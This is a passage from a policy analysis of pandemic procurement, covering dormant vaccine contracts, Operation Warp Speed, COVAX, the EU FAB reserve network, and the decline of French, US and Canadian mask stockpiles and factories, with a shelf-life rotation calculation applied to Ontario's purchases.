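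The UK signed two such contracts in July 2007, with GSK and Baxter. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, an official review of the UK's response, Hine (2010) explains that the firms used different technologies, which reduced the risk of both failing. Once the WHO declared a pandemic, ministers could order between 30 million and 132 million doses, the upper figure being enough for two doses per person. The UK Vaccine Industry Group, the manufacturers' trade body, wrote in its *H1N1 (Swine flu) Response Review* that the contracts had enabled significant investment and avoided complex negotiations during a crisis. Its members profit from such contracts, but Hine also thought that the UK might have gone short of vaccine without them.

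The contracts were tested in 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu, began to spread. The WHO announced the outbreak on 24 April but did not declare a pandemic until 11 June. GSK and Baxter were ready to start production before then, and on 8 May the UK's scientific advisers recommended ordering as early as possible. Because the contracts were dormant until the WHO declared a pandemic, officials had to negotiate a separate deal for early doses. They were still negotiating when the declaration came, so the UK bought no early vaccine. A contract with a second trigger, such as a decision by UK ministers, would have avoided the problem.

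Every manufacturer then struggled with low yields. The UK began vaccinating on 21 October, 180 days after the WHO announced the outbreak, and supplies were very limited at first. The US started distributing vaccine on 30 September, according to *Global Pandemic Preparedness*. That was 168 days after the virus was first identified in California, which would miss today's 130-day goal. Influenza was also an easy case, because the industry had decades of practice with it.

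By the time vaccine was plentiful, the UK needed much less of it. The virus was mild for most people, and trial results in October showed that one dose was enough instead of two. The government had ordered 90 million doses from GSK, including 30 million as insurance against the low yields. Baxter had agreed to a break clause, which lets the buyer stop deliveries, but GSK had not. In April 2010 GSK agreed that the UK would take just under 35 million doses. The Independent's *Swine flu plan cost £1.2bn but report praises response* reported that 23.9 million doses had arrived from GSK and 5 million from Baxter by July.

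Hine recommended that future contracts leave the final quantity open. British government break clauses usually cover the supplier's reasonable costs, like the termination payments discussed earlier. But a firm that may sell either 30 million or 132 million doses will not build capacity for 132 million at its own expense, so a government that wants the option of a very large order has to pay for it, even if it never uses it.

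### The queue and the border

Reserving a share of a factory's output does not guarantee a delivery date. David Salisbury, who led the UK's immunisation programme in 2009, told the UK's COVID-19 inquiry that delivery dates depended partly on when other countries triggered their own contracts (*Witness Statement of Professor David Maxwell Salisbury*, 2023). If several governments have reserved doses from one factory, each needs to know its place in line and what happens when yields are low.

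Countries without contracts waited longest for vaccine in the 2009 influenza pandemic. Thornton and colleagues report that 16 EU countries had advance purchase agreements that year, and that these left too little manufacturing capacity for the WHO and other buyers for at least the first year. The WHO had delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries by October 2010, according to *PIPDeploy*. Since 2011 it has tried to secure a share in advance through an arrangement that covers only influenza. Vaccine makers that receive influenza virus samples through the WHO's network promise to donate or sell it part of their pandemic output as they produce it, typically about 10% in total.

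Governments also put their own populations first. Australia told its domestic manufacturer, CSL, to meet Australian needs before exporting vaccine to the US (Fidler 2010, *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines*). Canada chose a Canadian supplier because it feared that other countries would restrict exports. The US postponed its pledged donation of 10% of its vaccine when its own supplies ran short. This pandemic was mild, and Fidler expects governments to guard their supplies more closely in a severe one.

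A purchaser can reduce this risk by choosing a supplier whose factory is on its own territory, although that factory may still need imported materials. It can also choose a supplier with a factory in a small country, whose government needs fewer doses for its own people and can therefore more credibly promise not to seize doses meant for export.

The EU still has a dormant influenza vaccine contract with the manufacturer Seqirus, which lets 17 countries buy up to 27.4 million doses once the WHO or the EU declares a pandemic, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission offers 17 countries the possibility to purchase over 27 million influenza*. In June 2024 the EU also bought up to 665,000 doses of bird flu vaccine, with an option on 40 million more, Agence Europe reported. That vaccine is for people at high risk of catching the virus from animals.

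The UK's influenza contracts were still in place when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Salisbury thinks the country would probably have responded well to a new influenza virus. The contracts were useless against a coronavirus, and they would also be useless against an engineered pathogen from outside the influenza family.

### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020, governments had to order COVID-19 vaccines before they existed, mostly from factories that could not yet make them. In many Operation Warp Speed contracts, the US government both paid for research and production lines during trials and promised to buy the resulting doses. Some firms, such as Pfizer, accepted only the promise to buy.

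By February 2021 the US had agreements worth $11.92 billion with Johnson & Johnson, Moderna and Pfizer for 700 million doses, about $17 a dose. Thornton and colleagues note that the global influenza vaccine market was worth only $5–6 billion a year before the pandemic. They think it reasonable to assume that such large guaranteed sales influenced how much firms invested. They can't say how much time the orders saved, because governments also subsidised research and regulators let companies run trial stages in parallel.

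Vaccination began in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. GAO counted 63.7 million doses released by the end of January, about a third of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to supply by the end of March. Deliveries then sped up, and by the deadline the US had nearly 200 million doses from all its suppliers. The programme was much faster than any earlier vaccine programme, but even the first injections came about 200 days later than the 130-day goal.

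### Why economists advised paying for capacity

A fixed price per dose gives a firm little reason to hurry. Suppose a government orders 100 million doses at $20 each, and the firm's existing lines can fill the order in ten months. The firm could finish in four months by spending another $300 million on more lines. It collects $2 billion either way, so it earns more by taking ten months unless other buyers are waiting. The AMC subsidies discussed earlier had the same weakness.

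Fines for late delivery are not much help. In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues argue that a fine close to the social cost of a delay would bankrupt most firms. They recommend that the buyer pay most of the cost of the extra lines and commit to buying the output. In the example, the government might pay $250 million of the $300 million cost, leaving the firm to pay $50 million, which is enough to discourage it from wasting money or entering with a vaccine it doesn't believe in.

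Paying for capacity also affects other buyers. An order filled from existing lines delays their doses and may raise the price they pay. Athey and colleagues (2022) noted that new lines have the opposite effect, because they can supply the next country once the first buyer has its doses. A government that pays for capacity is therefore less likely to end up bidding against its allies.

Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate by Castillo and colleagues (2021) that a course of COVID-19 vaccine was worth about $6,200 to society, while governments paid less than $60. Castillo and colleagues also calculated that a vaccine with 70% efficacy would be worth as much as one with 95% efficacy that arrived two months later.

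The $6,200 figure is an average, and it overstates what a government gains by adding a little more capacity, because the first courses go to the people most likely to die. A model by Ahuja and colleagues (2021) is more useful for deciding whether to add capacity. It estimates that the world built 6 billion doses of yearly capacity before trials had finished, which saved $1.6 trillion by making vaccines available three months sooner. Raising capacity to 14 billion doses would have more than doubled the saving. On those figures, each extra dose of yearly capacity would have been worth at least $200.

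These results depend on how much damage COVID-19 was doing each month, and several of the economists had urged governments to spend more. But the $200 estimate is about seven times what governments paid for a dose, so even if it were several times too high, the extra capacity would still have been worth the money. Each month saved would be worth more in a deadlier pandemic.

In the same model, the best portfolio for the average rich country had about 18 vaccine candidates, three times as many as Warp Speed funded. Vaccines that use the same technology tend to fail together, so variety matters as well as number. The model's August 2020 estimates were a 22% chance of success for each of the two leading mRNA vaccines and 29% for each of their four main rivals. Backing the four rivals gave a 63% chance of at least one success. Replacing one of them with an mRNA vaccine raised this to 66%, even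 though the replacement was less likely to succeed on its own. Both mRNA vaccines later succeeded, and a government that had backed only the four rivals would have missed them.

### COVAX's late deliveries

COVAX, the scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, had little chance to buy capacity early because it could sign contracts only for money it already held, and contributions took months to arrive. Development banks' strict lending rules also delayed payments from middle-income countries. COVAX made most of its commitments after rich countries had signed their own agreements. Agarwal and Reed (2022), cited by Glennerster and colleagues, estimate that signing later accounts for more than 60% of the delay in deliveries to poorer countries.

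COVAX's original target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, according to Itad, a consultancy that evaluated it for Gavi. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022. It had counted on an Indian manufacturer for much of its early supply, and India's export restrictions during its severe second wave in 2021 made the delay worse. Nine months after regulators approved the first vaccines, fewer than 8% of people in Africa had been vaccinated.

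When supply grew, COVAX faced a surplus instead of a shortage. Countries had also sought doses through regional schemes, direct deals and donations, and COVAX did not have full information about these. Thornton and colleagues warn that countries tend to use doses from direct deals and donations first, which can leave an international buyer with unwanted vaccine.

COVAX was therefore late mainly because it lacked money it could commit in the first weeks. Raising money after an outbreak starts is too slow. An international buyer would need cash reserves or a line of credit it could draw on without new approval. Glennerster and colleagues propose that rich countries guarantee such loans and that development banks prepare standard loan and purchase contracts in advance.

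### The EU's shortage and surplus

During the 2009 pandemic, EU countries struggled to get enough vaccine and accepted poor contract terms, according to *Transparency in Negotiation of European Union With Big Pharma on COVID-19 Vaccines*. In 2020 the European Commission negotiated jointly for all of them. *Making the most of EU advance purchases of medicines* (2021), by the European consumers' federation BEUC, credits joint negotiation with giving every member state access to vaccine regardless of its purchasing power. But BEUC found that the contracts did not set out in enough detail what companies had to do to reach full production. This mattered when deliveries fell short in early 2021. The Commission took one supplier, AstraZeneca, to court, and the company later settled.

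The shortage became a surplus within about a year. In December 2023 Politico counted at least 215 million doses that EU countries had thrown away, at an estimated cost of €4 billion. Some governments had already refused further deliveries, and Pfizer sued Poland and Hungary in a Brussels court that year. By then the Commission had renegotiated the Pfizer contract to spread deliveries over a longer period and let countries reduce their orders for a fee.

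Not all of this surplus was a mistake. By August 2020 some rich countries had ordered about five doses per person because they expected most vaccines to fail, but far more succeeded than expected. The EU's largest contract, for up to 1.8 billion doses from Pfizer and BioNTech, is harder to defend because the Commission signed it in May 2021, when the vaccine had been in use for months. Uncertainty about new variants was a reason to want more doses, but a smaller minimum purchase with an option to buy more would have covered that risk.

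By contrast, a later Commission contract with Moderna has no minimum purchase, like the HIPRA deal described earlier. It lets 17 countries order up to 146 million doses over four years, according to the European Commission. Such contracts cannot produce a surplus or a lawsuit over unwanted doses. This may be sensible for routine COVID-19 boosters, but it would be a poor model for pandemic capacity because it guarantees the manufacturer no income.

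### Emergent and other reserve factories

In 2012 the US government signed agreements with Emergent BioSolutions, Novartis and Texas A&M University to create three centres that could develop biodefence products and switch to pandemic vaccines in an emergency. Emergent, which also sells anthrax and smallpox vaccines to the US stockpile, used a plant in Baltimore for its centre. In June 2020 HHS gave the company an order worth about $628 million, mostly to reserve capacity there for COVID-19 vaccines.

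Emergent's plant had no record of making an approved product on a commercial scale, but it was soon making the key ingredients of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at the same time. In March 2021 it became public that material from the AstraZeneca vaccine had contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson ingredient, enough for up to 15 million doses. FDA inspectors then found poorly trained staff and inadequate cleaning. Production stopped in April and resumed in late July, and the US relied on other suppliers in the meantime. HHS ended the agreement that November. Congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine from Emergent had gone to waste.

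The government got the building and the reservation it had paid for, but not a workforce used to making large quantities of vaccine under inspection. Officials received warnings in 2020 about the plant's staffing and quality control, but by then there were few other plants they could use. Regular production would have exposed these weaknesses years earlier, when a contaminated batch would have cost money but not delayed a pandemic vaccine.

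In 2018 the UK government granted £65 million for a centre to strengthen British vaccine manufacturing, but this reserve plant was still unfinished when the pandemic began. The UK's COVID-19 inquiry heard that "a very considerable amount of dithering" was to blame, according to Newswav's *Covid inquiry*. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, which presented the inquiry's findings on vaccines in April 2026, endorsed buying vaccines before anyone knows whether they work and warned the government not to let the capability it had built up wither.

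Glennerster and colleagues would rather pay working manufacturers to keep spare lines, or to store equipment on site so that they can add lines quickly, than build plants to stand idle. Governments could also buy routine vaccines from each reserve plant in turn to keep the staff in practice. Germany took this approach in 2022, when it contracted with five manufacturers to maintain production that they could activate quickly for several vaccine technologies.

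### EU FAB

The EU's capacity contracts, signed in June 2023, also rely on manufacturers that are already operating. Pfizer reserves production lines in Ireland and Belgium for mRNA vaccines. Three Spanish firms cover protein-based vaccines, and Bilthoven Biologicals in the Netherlands covers vaccines that use a harmless virus as a carrier. Because the capacity is divided this way, only part of the reserved 325 million doses a year would be usable if only one technology worked.

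Even the full amount is only about 27 million doses a month, so giving two doses to each of the EU's 450 million people would take nearly three years. EU FAB could supply early doses for health workers and other essential staff, but the EU would still need large orders from other factories.

The cost is unclear because HaDEA (2022) announced the tender with a yearly budget of €160 million, while a European Commission factsheet gave €160 million as the overall budget. If the figure is yearly, the EU pays up to 49 cents a year for each dose it reserves. If it covers a full four-year contract, the fee is about 12 cents a year. Either would be cheap compared with the roughly $17 the US paid for a finished dose, provided the factories can deliver.

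It is uncertain whether the contractors can do this. According to HaDEA, they must keep plants and staff ready, monitor their supply chains and stockpile materials where necessary. Emergent's failure suggests that this is not enough unless plants also prove that they can perform. A stricter contract would require each plant to switch to an unfamiliar vaccine every year or two, make a full-scale batch and have regulators inspect it. The government could then withhold part of the fee from a plant that failed.

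A reserved line also needs a vaccine to make. In an emergency, the Commission would have to decide to buy one and then sign a purchase contract with delivery deadlines. If another company had invented the vaccine, that company would have to teach the contractor its production process. Rivals can cooperate, as Merck did when it made Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, but negotiating the terms after an outbreak starts would use up time the reservation is meant to save. Agreeing standard purchase and licensing terms in advance would remove much of that delay.

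The network is continuing for now. In its *Annual work plan 2025* (2025), HERA, the Commission's health emergency authority, promised further support despite a smaller health budget and said it might add other products. In 2026 HERA prepared a €34 million pilot that would extend the idea to protective gloves and FFP2 masks, the closest European equivalent of N95 respirators. Over three years, suppliers would hold stocks that the EU would have a priority right to buy. After each purchase, they would either refill the stock or reserve an equivalent amount of production.

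## Mask stockpiles and mask factories before and after COVID-19

The EU's plan to pay suppliers for a reserve of FFP2 masks, and for the capacity to refill it, has a precedent in France. In 2005 France began building up a national mask reserve and the French factories to supply it. The reserve held about 1.7 billion masks by 2009 but only about 100 million usable ones by the start of 2020, and by then one of the main factories had closed. Parliamentary inquiries later took sworn testimony and obtained internal emails that document the build-up and decline.

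### A reserve and the factories to supply it

In 2005 health officials feared that H5N1, a bird flu virus that had started infecting people, would cause a pandemic. France's health minister, Xavier Bertrand, travelled to Asia to see how governments there were preparing. According to his testimony in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Xavier Bertrand* (2020), the Chinese health minister warned him that if a pandemic struck both countries, China would keep its masks for itself, and that France would do the same. Bertrand came home convinced that France needed to produce its own masks.

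The government aimed for a billion FFP2 masks to protect exposed workers and a billion surgical masks for patients to wear to avoid infecting others. It based the surgical mask target on the assumption that up to 30% of the population, or about 20 million people, would fall ill and each need a box of 50.

Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet (2020) describe in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête*, a French Senate inquiry report, how the state signed agreements with four French manufacturers that together could make 150 million masks in the first year. One of them, Bacou-Dalloz, promised to reach 180 million FFP2 masks a year at its plant in Plaintel, Brittany, reportedly under a five-year agreement. Bertrand told the deputies that the factories had a guaranteed market because they would supply the population and every ministry.

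The approach worked while the state was filling its warehouses. In 2008 the director general of health told the stockpile agency to maintain production capacity in France that the state could call on in a pandemic. Orders to replace expired masks could have maintained that capacity. FFP2 masks bought from 2009 had a shelf life of five years, so keeping 700 million in stock would have taken about 140 million new masks a year, nearly as many as the factories made at the start. At 36 cents each, the average price of the FFP2 masks in the reserve in 2016, these would have cost about €50 million a year.

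### How France lost its reserve

The 2009 influenza pandemic was milder than officials had feared. France handed out 180 million FFP2 masks, and 132 million came back unused. Bertrand recalled a widespread feeling afterwards that the government had done and spent too much.

In 2011 the country's public health council advised limiting FFP2 masks to the most exposed workers, such as health staff treating infected patients. It also advised the state to keep a reserve of both types and rotate it through hospitals. The next year the director general of health proposed pausing FFP2 purchases until 2014, because the state still had about 500 million. He warned in his note that the French manufacturers could get into difficulty without orders. The pause lasted until January 2020.

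Officials later justified this with a 2013 policy document that made employers responsible for protecting their staff. Deroche and colleagues point out that the document let each employer decide whether to stock masks, and contained no instruction for the state to give up its own reserve. The state also had no system for checking whether employers had bought any masks. When COVID-19 arrived, supermarket chains found that most of their masks from 2009 were gone or had expired.

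Between 2010 and 2016 the state destroyed about 830 million FFP2 masks, worth roughly €300 million at 36 cents each. Its stock fell from 700 million to 700,000.

The surgical masks seemed safer because most had no expiry date. In 2014, however, a new European standard set a limit on how many bacteria a mask could carry. The health ministry did not formally request tests until April 2017, and the results arrived in September 2018. The samples failed, in some cases because they no longer filtered bacteria properly or were too hard to breathe through. The public health agency, Santé publique France, concluded that all 613 million masks bought in the early to mid-2000s were unusable. That left 99 million, of which 63 million were due to expire in 2019.

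Some of the rejected masks might still have been useful. The state had destroyed about 250 million of them by the end of 2019. According to a former health minister, Marisol Touraine, government laboratories tested some of the rest in April 2020 and found they filtered almost as well as when new. Paris had its own expired masks tested in February 2020. The laboratory declared them usable, and the city gave 2.5 million masks to local hospitals in March. A national rule for retesting old masks before destroying them would have cost very little.

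### The advice to hold a billion

François Bourdillon, then head of Santé publique France, had asked a panel of experts how large the reserve should be. He told deputies in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. François Bourdillon* (2020) that the panel had reported in August 2018 and put the need at a billion masks. In September he sent its recommendations to the health ministry and asked for a clear policy.

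The director general of health, Jérôme Salomon, replied by ordering 50 million masks, and another 50 million if the budget allowed. The firm order was too small even to replace the masks expiring in 2019. Santé publique France took more than eight months to place it, and only 33 million masks had arrived by the end of that year. The health minister told senators that nobody had informed her of the shortage until January 2020.

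The emails the senators obtained show that Salomon also sought changes to the experts' report. In February 2019 he wrote to Bourdillon that it would be awkward for a panel to suggest a stock of about a billion masks when the agency had not built one. He wanted to avoid hasty decisions that could cause problems, including for the budget. Bourdillon at first defended the panel's independence but then removed the references to a specific stock size. The published version said that France would need a billion masks in a pandemic, but that the size of the stock should depend on how many masks manufacturers could guarantee.

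Salomon's distinction is reasonable in principle, because guaranteed production can replace part of a stockpile. But officials had reduced the stock before they had any production to take its place. By the time Salomon made the distinction, the ministry had asked the medical technology industry what it could supply, and only one company had answered. It could make 8.2 million surgical masks a month after 12 weeks' notice, and France could claim 15% of them, or about 1.2 million a month. In the spring of 2020 the country used about 100 million masks a week.

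### Emergency prices and late deliveries

France placed its first large order, for 170 million FFP2 masks, on 25 February 2020. By mid-June it had bought 3.8 billion masks of all kinds for €2.8 billion, mostly from China. At worst, it paid €1 each for surgical masks that had cost 3 cents before the pandemic, and €4 each for FFP2 masks that had cost 36 cents.

Deroche and colleagues calculate that restoring the surgical reserve to a billion masks in 2018 would have cost €27 million. The same masks cost about €450 million during the crisis. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of stockpiling because it leaves out storage, the cost of replacing expired masks and the chance that no pandemic would come, but those factors don't change the conclusion much. If the state had to replace the extra masks every five years, they would cost about €5.4 million a year. Having them in a crisis would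 save €423 million, so before storage costs they would pay for themselves if the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 were above 1.3% a year. This calculation doesn't count the benefit of protecting people sooner.

The delays did more harm than the prices. One order for 8 million FFP2 masks, approved on 19 February, had no deliveries scheduled until 29 May. By early June, Santé publique France had received 1.1 billion of the 2.7 billion masks it had ordered. In late May, about 30% of the masks received were unusable or quarantined for further checks.

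The UK also paid heavily for buying late. The National Audit Office reported in November 2020 that the UK had spent £12.5 billion on PPE between February and July, and that the same goods would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. In its 2020–21 accounts, the health department wrote £8.7 billion off the value of its PPE, more than half of it because market prices had fallen and most of the rest because equipment was unsuitable, defective or likely to expire before use. An emergency buyer can therefore lose money both by paying peak prices and by ordering too much because it does not know which deliveries will arrive.

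### Export bans, seizures and higher bidders

The Chinese minister's 2005 warning proved accurate. In early April 2020, China allowed only factories on an approved list to export protective equipment. The list left out some factories already making masks for the French state. Chinese customs also required cleared goods to be at the airport five days before the flight. Bulgaria, Ukraine and Morocco banned exports of the fabric used in masks and gowns, so factories in France ran short of materials too.

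Some suppliers sold to other buyers. On the night of 27 March, 2 million surgical masks that the French state had ordered went to a buyer offering more. In another case, the price rose between the negotiation and the signing, and France had to settle for fewer than the 50 million FFP2 masks it wanted. French buyers sometimes had only a few hours to negotiate and draw up a contract, and they could not insist on guarantees of quality or delivery. A contract signed years earlier could have included such guarantees, but it would not have stopped the Chinese government from holding the goods at the border.

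On 3 March, France also requisitioned all FFP2 masks held by companies and public bodies, and surgical masks held by manufacturers and distributors. Later decrees extended this to new production. According to Deroche and colleagues, no other large European country did this, and it produced very little. Most of the requisitioned masks came from firms already supplying Santé publique France. Meanwhile, supermarkets mostly could not order surgical masks for their staff until after 23 March.

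Seizures can also discourage companies from storing masks for the next pandemic, since a company has less reason to store masks it expects to lose. This undermines a policy of making employers responsible for their own supplies. A government that wants private reserves should promise in advance not to seize them, or at least to pay a fixed price for them.

### How long new production took

In March 2020 France had four established makers of medical masks, which together produced 3.5 million a week, according to a government reply to the Assemblée nationale. The state placed all its orders with these four in the first weeks. New companies then began making masks, and by October the country was producing 77 million a week.

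If production had risen steadily over those 30 weeks while the country kept using 100 million masks a week, French factories would have made about 1.2 billion of the 3 billion masks needed, leaving a gap of 1.8 billion. The 1.7 billion masks that France had in 2009 would have covered almost all of that gap while French industry expanded, even without imports.

Other governments expanded production faster. In late January 2020 Taiwan decided to add 92 production lines. The finance ministry paid for the machines, the army assembled them and private manufacturers ran them. Output rose from 2 million to 20 million masks a day, and Taiwan no longer depended on Chinese factories. South Korea used tax cuts, hiring support and overtime subsidies, and raised output from 10 million masks a week in February to 273 million by the end of August. A government that owned spare machines, or had an option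 to buy them, could save some of the time needed to expand production in an engineered pandemic.

### Whether the state was at fault

Families of people who died of COVID-19 sued the French state over its preparations. In October 2023 an appeal court in Paris ruled that the state was at fault for failing to keep enough masks to fight a pandemic, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The compensation was small, and in one case the widow received €3,750 and two children €1,000 each.

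The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned that ruling in October 2025 in *Ministre de la santé et de la prévention c/ consorts F* and found that the state had not been at fault. The judges reasoned that a shortage discovered afterwards does not prove that the state had neglected its duty to prepare, and that preparation depends on the resources a state can reasonably devote to one threat among many. France had recognised the risk of a dangerous respiratory pathogen in 2004, regularly revised its policy on masks and kept a national stock of 100 million.

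The senators asked whether officials had made good decisions, while the judges asked whether the law required better ones. After this ruling, French citizens will find it very hard to use the courts to make the state keep a reserve of a particular size. A manufacturer with a signed contract, however, can sue for what the state agreed to pay, so long contracts may protect a reserve better than a general legal duty to be prepared.

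### The US stockpile

The US went through a similar cycle, though its reserve was never as large as France's. Its Strategic National Stockpile released about 85 million N95 respirators during the 2009 pandemic and did not replace them. In March 2020 the stockpile sent out roughly 12 million N95s, along with 30 million other masks, in three shipments over two weeks. If 5 million workers had each used one N95 a day, as in the earlier example, 12 million would have lasted less than two and a half days.

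*The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023), by the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS), concludes that staff distributed what they had efficiently, delivering about 90% of the relevant stock. The problem was what the government had chosen to buy. Planners gave priority to products that are not sold commercially, such as treatments for anthrax and nerve agents, and bought less of what hospitals could normally order for themselves.

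That rule makes sense for a local emergency, when a hospital can get masks from a supplier in another state. In a pandemic, every hospital orders at once. US hospitals kept little stock because they relied on frequent deliveries, and most of the manufacturers were abroad. Some hospitals ended up buying protective equipment from paint shops and beauty salons.

Officials had plenty of warning. Reviews of the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic had both stressed the need for domestic manufacturing. In August 2019 the US government simulated an influenza pandemic in a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion. The exercise found that the world's factories could not meet US demand and that countries would keep supplies for their own citizens. The health department circulated the results in January 2020, the month of the first US COVID-19 cases. The French and US governments both understood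 the danger of relying on imports, but neither had a contract or a budget that obliged it to act.

The inspector general's six recommendations included that the stockpile take foreign supply chains into account when deciding what to buy, and that officials work to increase its funding. By January 2025 the inspector general had recorded all six as implemented. Officials could meet the funding recommendation without securing an increase, so its implementation doesn't show that the stockpile now has enough respirators.

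### Canada's new mask makers

In 2020 many Canadian companies started making masks after the federal and provincial governments appealed for help. In Global News' *Canada's once booming PPE industry is now 'running on fumes'*, Barry Hunt, the president of the manufacturers' association, said that 90% of the businesses had closed or moved into other industries, and that the association had only 15 members left. He blamed the federal and Ontario governments for giving their large orders to two established firms.

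The first was 3M, an American company with a factory in Ontario. In August 2020 the two governments announced that they would invest C$47 million in 3M's production of N95s and that 3M would supply them with the masks over five years. The other was Medicom, based in Quebec, which won a ten-year federal contract for 20 million N95s and 24 million surgical masks a year.

Two smaller companies received money to build factories but no orders to keep them running. George Irwin, who ran a toy company, put about C$6 million into a mask plant and received a grant of about C$2 million from Ontario. He said neither government ever bought a mask from him, and his company went into receivership. Swenco, which makes parts for safety shoes, received a similar grant. It installed 11 machines that could make at least 25 million masks a month, but the plant was idle when Global News visited.

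Swenco's idle plant could make about 300 million masks a year, nearly seven times as many as Medicom's contract covered. Ontario had helped pay for the machines but had no agreement to keep them available. A capacity contract might have kept them available for a modest yearly fee, and small regular orders would have tested whether the plant could make masks to the required standard.

The governments disputed that they had abandoned Canadian industry. Ontario said it would buy 93% of the PPE it expected to need over the following 18 months from manufacturers in Canada. The federal government said that its needs had changed as the pandemic evolved. Both statements can be true even if most of the new firms failed, because a few large suppliers can meet ordinary demand. But the country would want the spare capacity it lost in the next pandemic.

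### France's orders after the crisis

French manufacturers had similar trouble once the first wave passed. By late May 2020, textile companies that had switched to making washable masks were stopping production and building up unsold stock. Some public bodies bought cheaper imports, even though the state was refunding local authorities part of the cost of their masks. Industry representatives warned that companies would feel betrayed and might not help again.

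Makers of medical masks had better prospects, because the state planned to renew their contracts in early 2021 for up to four years. In Brittany, the supermarket group Intermarché invested in a factory designed to make 135 million masks a year. According to Région Bretagne, the factory had a state order before production began. Former workers from Plaintel were involved in plans for a cooperative that would make 20 million.

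The state's later orders were not always dependable. The opposition deputy Manon Bouquin (2025), in *Bon déroulement de la constitution du stock stratégique de masques FFP2*, asked the government why it had cancelled an order for 60 million FFP2 masks in January 2025, three months after awarding it. She put the order at about a fifth of the strategic stock and said the cancellation threatened the future of the companies involved. The government may have had a good reason, such as a flaw in the tender. But the cancellation, like those of the mRNA awards in the US, gives manufacturers a reason to doubt later orders.

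### Did lasting orders keep factories open?

The French and Canadian cases allow a rough comparison between factories that had continuing government orders and those that did not.

| Manufacturer | Government support | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bacou-Dalloz, later Honeywell (Plaintel) | Agreement from 2005, but France ordered no FFP2 masks between 2011 and 2020 | Factory closed in 2018 |
| Macopharma and Paul Boyé (France) | Agreements from 2005, with the same gap in orders | Still making masks in 2020 |
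| 3M (Ontario) | Investment and a five-year supply deal from 2020 | Received large orders while smaller firms closed |
| Irwin (Ontario) | Grant but no orders | Company went into receivership |
| Swenco (Ontario) | Grant but no orders | Factory idle |

The Plaintel plant is the best-known example of a mask factory lost after orders stopped. Honeywell bought it in 2010 and closed it in 2018. The trade union SUD Industrie, which was campaigning for a cooperative to replace the plant, blamed state failures and the pursuit of profit (*Pour sauver des vies, fabriquons des masques*, 2020). ADI Nouvelle-Aquitaine (2024), a regional development agency, links the closure of many French factories to a fall in mask purchases by government and employers. Deroche and colleagues are certain that the lack of orders contributed to the industry's decline.

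The loss of state orders may not fully explain why Honeywell closed its Plaintel mask factory. Macopharma and Paul Boyé also had no state orders for FFP2 masks in those years and kept producing, so a factory with enough other customers can survive. Honeywell, a multinational, could choose where to make its masks and might have closed Plaintel even with some French orders. The closure also came several years after the last deliveries to the state, so other causes could have contributed.

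The Canadian comparison is even weaker, because the governments did not choose their suppliers at random. 3M was a large, experienced company with customers around the world, and even without a government contract it would probably have outlasted a toy company's new mask business. Demand also collapsed everywhere as the emergency eased and cheap imports returned. Hunt's figure of 90% combines firms that failed with firms that successfully moved on to something else, and his association had an interest in winning orders for its members.

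A more convincing study would compare companies that narrowly won a government tender with companies that narrowly lost, and follow both for several years. It would also record whether each plant could still produce good masks at short notice, because a factory can stay in business by replacing its mask machines with more profitable equipment.

The evidence shows that a construction grant is not enough to keep a plant running when it has no customers. For masks, the simplest remedy is to make the yearly replacement order large enough to keep the factories busy. In France, an order of about 140 million FFP2 masks a year could have done this. If a government wants more capacity than its replacement orders can support, it also has to pay for the idle machines.

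## Rotating stock before it expires

Yearly replacement orders can keep a mask factory busy, but a government then needs a use for the masks being replaced. Rotation sends those masks to hospitals before they expire.

When a distributor ships the oldest boxes and replaces them, the hospital pays its usual price, and the government pays for the warehouse space and the cost of keeping money tied up in stock. If the reserve holds a more expensive product than hospitals would choose, the government may also have to cover the difference. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Marketing, Stockpiling, and Distribution* (2023) recalled that during the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese respirators sold in the US for less than it cost American factories to make their own. If a domestic respirator cost 20 cents more than an import, rotating 40 million a year would require $8 million a year in subsidies,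 not counting storage.

### How much stock can rotate

Ordinary use limits how much a government can keep fresh this way. Suppose hospitals use U respirators a year and the reserve holds S. A new respirator has to wait for the S units ahead of it to leave, which takes S ÷ U years. If the wait is longer than the usable shelf life, L, the respirator expires in the warehouse. So without waste:

*largest stock = U × L*

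N95 respirators can last about five years. A military order in the Defense Logistics Agency's *Procurement of N95 Respirator Masks for Redstone Arsenal* (2026), for example, specified a shelf life of 60 months. If hospitals use 40 million respirators a year, the limit is 200 million. It falls to 180 million if they want at least six months of shelf life left on delivery. It also halves if hospitals buy half their respirators from other suppliers, because only respirators that pass through the reserve count towards U.

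*Potential Demand for Respirators and Surgical Masks During a Hypothetical Influenza Pandemic* (Carias, Rainisch et al., 2015) estimates that US health and emergency workers would need between 1.7 billion and 3.5 billion respirators in its main scenario. A reserve of 200 million would cover 6% to 12% of that. The reserve doesn't have to meet all the demand if factories can expand production, but in the earlier example of 5 million workers using one respirator a day, it would run out 40 days into a 90-day ramp time.

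A government can hold more than the limit if it accepts some waste:

*units wasted each year = S ÷ L − U*

The government would have to replace 90 million of the 450 million respirators in that example each year. Hospitals would use 40 million of the old ones and the government would throw away the other 50 million, a loss of $25 million a year at 50 cents each. That may be a reasonable price for the protection, but it has to be in the budget from the start. Reusable respirators would reduce the waste because they last much longer.

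### Ontario's contracts

Ontario has bought far more stock than it can rotate. In 2020 and 2021 the province signed five-year contracts with local manufacturers, partly to keep them in business. Supply Ontario, the agency that inherited the contracts, gives the goods to public bodies for free. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Supply Ontario* (2025) has enough data to compare the province's purchases with the rotation limit.

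| | N95 respirators | Surgical masks |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in 2024/25 | 25 million | 188 million |
| Distributed in 2024/25 | 5.5 million | 39 million |
| Shelf life | 5 years | 2 years |
| Rotation limit (U × L) | 27.5 million | 78 million |
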